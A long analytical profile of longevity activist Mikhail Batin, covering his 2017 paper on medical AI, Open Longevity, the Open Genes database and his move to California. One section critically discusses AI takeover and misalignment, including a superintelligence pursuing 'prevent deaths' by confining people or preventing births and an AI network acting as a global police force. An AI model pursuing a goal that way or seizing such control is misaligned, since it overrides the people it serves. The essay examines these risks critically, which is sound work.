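If a person's yearly risk of death is now *r*, aging raises it to *r* × 2^(*t*/7) after *t* years. To keep it at *r*, medicine must divide it by a factor that also doubles every seven years, which means cutting the risk at each age by about 9.4 percent every year. A person whose risk never rose would always have the same average number of years ahead, which is the threshold of escape velocity. Each yearly doubling of AI therefore has to deliver a cut of about 9.4 percent. If it delivers 3 percent, people still age towards death, only more slowly, even though AI doubles seven times as often as their risk.

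The authors' history of medical AI suggests that the link is weak. They write that an expert system diagnosed better than doctors in 1979, yet almost four decades later most medical systems still followed simple rules, such as reacting when the heart rate passes a certain level. They blame unlabelled data, regulation, and disputes over insurance and liability. They also admit that medicine adopts AI slowly and that the growth of AI may flatten out. In the conclusion, they drop these serious qualifications and write that they have "shown" that exponential growth makes AI more likely to help against the rising risk of death, though they have only given a reason to hope so.

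### The case for a medical superintelligence

If AI can defeat aging, people will die because of any delay in developing it. Batin and his co-authors cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 100,000 lives lost a day, the same number Batin had used in 2007 for deaths from aging. But Turchin also rates AI as the greatest threat to humanity, which is a reason not to rush it. At that rate, a year's delay would mean 36.5 million deaths, about half a percent of the people alive in 2017. Even if we ignore future generations, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Turchin credits Bostrom with the view that preventing extinction should come first, because extinction is the only mistake humanity cannot repair.

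The 2017 paper contains no such calculation, but it suggests that the medical route to superintelligence may be the safer one. The most confident statement of this is in the abstract: "Medical AI's value system is focused on human benefit." The two-part argument takes up less than a page, in a section that begins by placing AI safety outside the paper's scope.

The first is that doctors want AI to preserve lives while armies want it to destroy them, so a medical AI should do less harm if it keeps its creators' values. The second is that brain implants would lead to the Upgrade Net, whose values would be those of the people in it. The authors add that AI built from uploaded human minds may be less likely to improve itself rapidly and without limit, because such minds are complex and opaque.

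They then hedge more than a reader of the abstract would expect. They say medical AI may be safer *if* there are exceptions to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They presumably mean that an AI that became intelligent through medicine might pick up medicine's values along with its skills. They also concede that medical AI could increase the danger. It might lead to AI modelled on the brain, which Bostrom considers risky, or it might be less tightly controlled than military AI and begin runaway self-improvement.

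I think the first part fails, as any such argument would, because the authors assume what they need to prove. Building an AI that "keeps the values of its creators" is the central problem of AI safety. Most of the medical systems they review have no real value system anyway. A program that finds tumours in scans matches images to labels without acquiring the hospital's concern for patients. The toxicity models they recommend for drug discovery would be just as useful to somebody looking for a poison.

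Even if engineers managed to give a superintelligence the goal of preventing deaths, it could pursue that goal by confining everyone to a safe room, or by preventing births, since people who are never born never die. Doctors avoid such conclusions because they care about many things besides survival, and someone would have to build all of those concerns into the machine too. In a mild example of how far a medical aim can stretch, the paper suggests that a simple brain implant could control people's emotions to prevent road rage and suicide, but it does not discuss who would decide which emotions to control.

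The contrast with military AI also fails on the most important point, because the authors want the Upgrade Net to act as a "global police force" that identifies terrorists and stops other people from building dangerous AI. A network able to do that everywhere has military power, whatever its origins. A year later Turchin wrote that an AI must be military at some stage to take over the world. He also listed the people who might cause a catastrophe, including terrorists, mad scientists and rogue dictators, all of whom have human values. Connecting human brains does not exclude such people, and the first to upgrade themselves would have a great advantage over everyone else.

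The argument is partly right, because a system that nobody built as a weapon is less likely to kill people by design, and medical developers usually test treatments for harm before selling them. A medical purpose therefore gives some protection against deliberate misuse, but much less against an AI that pursues the wrong goal by accident, which is the danger Bostrom and Turchin worry about most. The comparison also does not match how AI has developed, since the strongest models of 2026 are general-purpose systems that came from neither hospitals nor armies.

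### What Batin himself thinks about AI

Batin is listed first of the five authors, but the e-mail address under his name and Turchin's is Turchin's, and the authors do not state who wrote what. Some parts can be attributed with fair confidence. The passage on safety refers readers to Turchin's own work, and the plans A, B and C for surviving until immortality are his usual scheme. Batin had called for the search for combinations in his own name in 2014, with genes as well as drugs, and the definition of a biomarker cites a 2011 publication by Moskalev and Batin. The patient organisations are also close to Batin's interests. As a signatory he is answerable for the whole paper, but it would be unsafe to quote the claim about medical superintelligence as his personal view.

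AI plays a much smaller part when Batin speaks alone. In *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, an interview that appears to date from 2021, he allows ten years to set up a megaproject on aging and ten more to get the first results on extending human life, which would come in about 2040–2045. He remarks that forecasts put the emergence of strong AI at the same dates, but he does not say that one will cause the other, and he does not mention AI again. AI was the main "game changer" in the 2017 paper, but in the interview he would rather discuss a plan than a date, and he puts his hopes in open data, large public programmes and people who organise.

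He was also more cautious about timelines than in 2012, when he thought ten years would be enough for a megaproject to succeed. He said of uploading that we do not yet know what the personality we are trying to save from death really is, and he listed modelling brain functions among the tasks still to be done. The sources on his career contain no statements by him about AI from 2023 to 2026, though he may well have made some.

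## Open Longevity and the move to California

Batin pursued these hopes through Open Longevity, which he had co-founded with Anastasia (Nastya) Egorova. She had a background in business and creative design and had studied at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. According to Live Forever Club's *Nastya Egorova*, she is joint chief executive of Open Longevity and vice-president of the Science for Life Extension Foundation.

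### A start in 2016, not 2020

Open Longevity is older than Batin suggests in *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, where he says, "In 2020, we created Open Longevity." It probably began in the second half of 2016. An undated Fight Aging! post, *Mikhail Batin and the Open Longevity Project*, reprints an account of a meeting with Batin when he was in the United States for a conference on treatments for aging. The account describes Open Longevity as "started few months ago", and Robbins and Niedernhofer (2017), in *Advances in Therapeutic Approaches to Extend Healthspan*, date the conference to 22–25 January 2017. Batin's 2017 paper with Turchin also mentions the project.

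The date Batin himself gives may refer to a second beginning. He mentions it just after explaining that the organisation needed to become international, and adds that he and Egorova then became very active on social media. By then its work had also shifted from clinical trials to databases and advocacy.

### Trials that patients start

The first plan was to test drugs in people without waiting for a pharmaceutical company. Some approved medicines may also slow aging, but hardly anyone had tested them for that in healthy middle-aged people. Batin proposed a patients' organisation whose members would start a trial, take part in it and own the data. Professionals would supervise the protocol, the analysis and the publication. Other people who took supplements or changed their diet would have medical tests before and after, and an online platform would pool the results.

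For a pilot, the team chose a combination of statins, which lower cholesterol, and sartans, which lower blood pressure. Fight Aging! praised the plan to run trials but criticized the choice of treatments. It argued that neither a polypill of existing heart drugs nor a calorie restriction mimetic, a drug that imitates the effects of eating less, was worth pursuing while better options existed. It favored trials of navitoclax or piperlongumine, candidate drugs for clearing senescent cells, which have stopped working normally and damage the tissue around them.

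Batin's choice is easier to defend for a first trial in healthy volunteers because doctors already prescribe statins and sartans. The case for the other two drugs depended, as Fight Aging! acknowledged, on results in mice carrying over to humans. The harder problem was showing that the drugs slowed aging. Fewer heart attacks among the volunteers would only have confirmed that the drugs do what they are prescribed to do, so the team would have needed reliable biomarkers.

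The online platform had a worse problem, since people who expect a treatment to work often feel better after it. *From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026) gives the example of the physiologist Eugen Steinach, who from 1912 performed vasectomies on elderly men to rejuvenate them. More than a hundred Viennese doctors and professors had the operation, and the poet W. B. Yeats claimed a "second puberty" after his. The apparent rejuvenation was a placebo effect, which tests before and after the operation would not have exposed without a comparison group.

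The pilot does not appear to have produced published results. About four years later, in *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, Batin still listed patient-initiated trials among the tools the movement needed.

### Open Genes

Open Longevity's most substantial product is Open Genes, a free database of genes linked to aging. Batin wanted it as groundwork for combined treatments, because researchers first "need to know what to combine". The organisation announced it in January 2023. *Open Genes* (Rafikova, Nemirovich-Danchenko and colleagues, 2023) described the database in *Nucleic Acids Research* that September, and Batin and Egorova are among the paper's 13 authors.

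The database covers 2,402 genes and draws on more than 1,700 publications. A gene needs to meet only one of 12 criteria to be included. For example, altering it may lengthen or shorten an animal's life, its activity may change with age, or one of its variants may be more common in very long-lived people. The team sorts the genes into five levels of confidence. Researchers have extended the lives of mammals by altering the 25 genes in the top level, which also have variants associated with long life in humans.

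The evidence for most of the list is much weaker. Only 323 genes reach any of the top four levels, and the other 2,079, or 87 percent, are in the lowest. Many are there because their activity changes with age, which could be a result of aging and not a cause. GenAge, an older database described in *Human Ageing Genomic Resources*, lists 307 human genes, about as many as the better-supported part of Open Genes. Fight Aging!'s *The Open Genes Database of Associations with Aging and Longevity* (2023) warns that many reported effects on lifespan may turn out to be experimental error, but also says thousands of genes could plausibly play some part.

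The main improvement is that Open Genes records more detail, with up to 35 facts about each lifespan experiment, including the temperature, the number of animals, their age at treatment and how long the untreated ones lived. The lifespan of the untreated animals matters a great deal because it varies so much between experiments. Untreated mice of one common laboratory strain have a median lifespan of just over 500 days in some experiments and more than 900 in others. A treatment that adds 30 percent to a median of 550 days brings it to 715, which is still well below the more than 900 days that untreated mice reach elsewhere, so the treatment may only have made up for poor conditions.

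Rafikova and colleagues also checked whether the top genes work in the same direction in animals and people. They had data to compare ten of the 25, and eight matched. For instance, where suppressing a gene lengthened an animal's life, centenarians tended to carry variants that make it less active. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because chance alone would produce at least eight matches out of ten about one time in 18. Three of the eight genes also belong to the same growth-signalling system, so they are not really independent. Another, AGTR1, makes the receptor that sartans block, which gives the 2017 pilot a little support in retrospect. The support from mammalian lifespan experiments comes from a single mouse study.

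When the interviewer for *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging* asked whether the database was wanted by researchers, Batin answered, "We hope it will be." At least one prominent group has since used it. In *Network-driven discovery of repurposable drugs targeting hallmarks of aging*, Gross, Ehlert and colleagues (2026) placed 2,358 genes from Open Genes on a map of interactions between human proteins. They then looked for existing drugs that act close to the genes behind each major process of aging and push gene activity back towards a younger pattern.

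The team could fully test eight drugs known to extend life in mice, and the method picked out all eight. It also picked out three of seven drugs that had failed to extend life in mice. The team used only genes from the top two confidence levels for this check because the others added too much noise. Batin had called network theory his "next big step", and Open Longevity has a network theory project called Aging Nets, but none of the study's five authors lists Open Longevity as an affiliation.

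The database had few resources. Shortly after a preprint of the paper came out, Open Genes wrote an appeal for support that mentions bugs and a lack of volunteers. The page credits one sponsor.

### Four genes in flies

Batin wanted to do more than collect other people's results. Open Longevity paid a laboratory in Istanbul for a year's work on combinations of four genes in fruit flies, as a small test of his 2014 case for combined interventions. He has not named the laboratory, though one author of the Open Genes paper worked at Bogazici University in the city. The laboratory spent much of the time breeding lines of flies with the chosen genes switched on or off. Batin said there were preliminary results but did not describe them. The work stopped for lack of money before the interview came out, and he hoped to restart it.

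A full test of four genes, each either altered or left alone, needs 16 groups, which is manageable in flies. One group is unaltered, four have a single change and 11 have combinations. Without the single-change groups, nobody could tell whether a combination does more than its parts.

But fly experiments are unreliable, as Batin's own database shows. Rafikova and colleagues found conflicting results for 45 percent of the genes tested in flies, against about 10 percent in mammals. They suggest that the lifespan of flies depends heavily on conditions that are hard to control. The comparison may make mammal experiments look more reliable than they are, because a gene tested only once cannot have conflicting results. Open Longevity could not pay for the work in Istanbul, and even a striking result there would have needed repeating in another laboratory.

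### Politics before money

Batin thinks such shortages have a political cause. Funders want results before they pay for research on aging. When scientists bring animal results, funders object that these are not human data, which cost vastly more. He was "horrified" that scientists at a respected American programme that tests drugs in mice were happy to receive another half million dollars, when he thought 500 million would not be enough. "Only political pressure can move things, and it has to come first," he said. His model is Mary Lasker, whose campaign against cancer in the United States demanded money so that serious research could begin.

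In 2021 Batin welcomed plans for an American agency for ambitious health research and hoped Congress would give it $6.5 billion. The resulting agency, ARPA-H, allocated $144 million in March 2026 to biomarkers of aging and tests of drugs to slow it, according to Bozrova. That is less than a third of the sum Batin had called inadequate for the field.

Batin wants the resulting data to be open and free of patents. He argues that companies hide data for commercial reasons and that the need to make a profit steers them towards simple products. He proposes work they leave undone, such as measuring gene activity in every human organ at different ages, which he thinks would cost several hundred million dollars. He advises investors to give 10 percent of their money to open, non-profit research, "Or better, 100%". He says the Soviet rocket designer Sergei Korolyov would never have sent Yuri Gagarin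 into space if the flight had needed to pay for itself.

The comparison is good, but the state paid for Korolyov's rockets, so Batin's alternative to commerce depends on winning the political argument first. Until then he relies on volunteers, which he admits is difficult because research on aging takes much more knowledge than picking up litter in a park. He also concedes that he may be wrong about business, that companies could produce at least a weak cure, and that the choice may turn out to be "either commerce or nothing".

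### Asking strangers how long they want to live

Batin's most original idea about campaigning is that activists should test their methods as biologists test drugs. He wants polls and "social experiments" that try different ways of persuading people, alone and in combination. He dreams of a social network that learns from its results and gets steadily better at convincing people. He does not discuss how to keep the network's claims accurate, though a system that learns only from what persuades people could easily learn to exaggerate.

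The closest practical example of this is "Say Forever", a street campaign that Egorova co-founded. Once a month, volunteers with the slogan on their shirts stop strangers and ask how long they want to live. The campaign resembles the actions Turchin described in IEET's *I am an International Radical Life Extension Activist*, where he thanked Batin and others who had organised them with him.

The instructions from Say Forever! set one hypothesis for volunteers to test each month. One September, they tested whether curiosity about the future affects answers to the main question by first asking people if they would like to see the world in 300 years. Another month's script had volunteers ask people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10. In the main question, volunteers ask people to imagine a treatment that is affordable, has no side effects and keeps them young in body and mind for as long as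 they like. This wording addresses Batin's old complaint that people imagine spending the extra years in bed.

The survey is weak research. Volunteers choose the place and the people, and those who stop to talk may be unusually open to the idea. The instructions call it an "outreach campaign" as well as data collection, and an interviewer wearing the slogan has already hinted at the preferred answer. Even if curious people want longer lives, making someone curious might not change their mind. The campaign could easily test this by tossing a coin before each conversation to decide whether to ask about the future before or after asking how long the person wants to live. If people asked about the future first wanted longer lives than the others, the question would have influenced them.

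### Does talk of immortality put people off?

The interviewer pressed Batin on whether his stance was too radical, since it might alienate people or hurt the reputation of the whole field, and most advocates prefer to speak of healthy aging. Batin replied that the words "fighting death" expose an inconsistency he had complained about since 2007, that society fights other causes of death but not aging. He counts work on malaria, hunger and road accidents as part of the same struggle, and says he concentrates on aging because it kills the most people. He also thinks somebody has to bark like a guard dog. He compared his group to Greenpeace, Greta Thunberg and the animal rights organisation PETA, and said that an "unrelenting minority" always starts change.

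Some evidence supports the interviewer's worry. In *Life exists beyond 50*, a forum discussion of street pickets, one reader asked whether anyone would trust the person holding the sign, and another thought such rhetoric made transhumanists less credible. These readers already knew the movement, so strangers might be harsher. Institutions also seem to prefer milder language. More than 80 researchers and experts signed a 2026 paper asking the European Union for a programme on "healthy ageing and longevity", according to the International Longevity Alliance's *The need to increase support for healthy ageing and longevity research*. The Alliance grew out of the Longevity Party, which Batin helped to start.

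Batin can cite the same history in his favor. Fight Aging!'s *A Report from the 2nd Scripps Symposium on the Biology of Aging*, about the 2017 conference he attended, says that researchers still avoided discussing radical life extension in public, but that the idea of treating aging as a medical condition had spread far beyond the small groups that first argued for it. This fits his claim that radicals make noise so that scientists can get on with their work, though better results in mice could also explain the change. Fight Aging! is also an advocate, so it has a reason to believe that advocacy works.

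His examples of successful radicals, such as Greenpeace, prove less than he thinks, because stubborn minorities that changed nothing tend to be forgotten. The two sides may also be talking about different audiences. Radical language could attract volunteers while putting off donors and officials. Open Longevity seems to fit this pattern a little, since it found activists in many countries but could not keep one fly laboratory going. When the interviewer asked whether the theory might be wrong, Batin called it "a good question" and said this was why he wanted social experiments. He has not yet run an experiment comparing "live forever" with "stay healthy longer" on potential donors.

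### Leaving Russia

Under what Batin calls "mild authoritarianism", campaigners in Russia could still influence politicians by rallying voters, as he had tried to do from 2007. He says this later became virtually impossible because the authorities crushed any genuine local initiative and repression began. He still thinks political pressure is the right method, but that nobody can use it in Russia today.

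He broke with Russia over the war in Ukraine. He considers life extension "inherently anti-war", and says that before the war he argued on Russian television against escalation. He and Egorova then moved to the United States, and he settled in Los Angeles.

*Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging* gives two dates for the move. The introduction says he came "a couple of years ago", while Batin says they moved after the war began, by which he presumably means the full-scale invasion of February 2022. The profile mentions the Open Genes paper as recent, so it dates from September 2023 or later, and two full years before that could fall before the invasion. More likely the introduction rounded up. *Open Longevity Foundation Announces Open Genes Database*, the press release of January 2023, already places the organisation in California, which suggests that they moved between February 2022 and the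 end of that year. (Lifespan.io's undated directory page, *Open Longevity*, still calls it "Russian based".)

Batin chose California because he is sure that someone will discover the cure for aging there. He says that the United States has plenty of money but that support for the idea is lukewarm, and that Americans see the fight against death as a pastime for the rich.

Russia now has a national project, "New Health Preservation Technologies", that broadly resembles the one Batin asked for in 2007. The government has budgeted 17.954 billion roubles (about 192 million euros) for it in 2027–2029, according to 15min's *192 mln. eurų*. The Greek news site Madata puts the project at 26 billion dollars, over a hundred times as much, so the two figures are very unlikely to measure the same thing. Putin's daughter Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist, wants people first to reach 85 to 90 through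 healthy habits and check-ups, and then to try to "cheat God or nature", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin's Daughter Says Fear of Death Will Drive Advances Against Aging* (2026). In November 2026 the Kurchatov Institute, which a close friend of Putin runs, and a Moscow surgery centre set up a bank of blood from long-lived primates, according to Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026). Batin had expected public pressure to produce such a programme, but this one came from the country's leadership, with people close to the president in prominent roles, and no source credits Batin with any influence on it.

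The last dated work under Batin's name is the Open Genes paper of September 2023, and the profile followed it. Egorova has been more visible since. In 2026 she hosted a live stream that linked rallies in 15 cities, from Stockholm to Caracas, for Fund Longevity, a campaign for research money. The speakers included Yuri Deigin and Ilia Stambler, both from Batin's earlier circles, but the programme does not list Batin. The rallies may have been small, since Fund Longevity's page for Prague lists five attendees. The group planned further actions for 1 October 2026, according to the International Longevity Alliance's *Longevity Day and Month of October 2026*.
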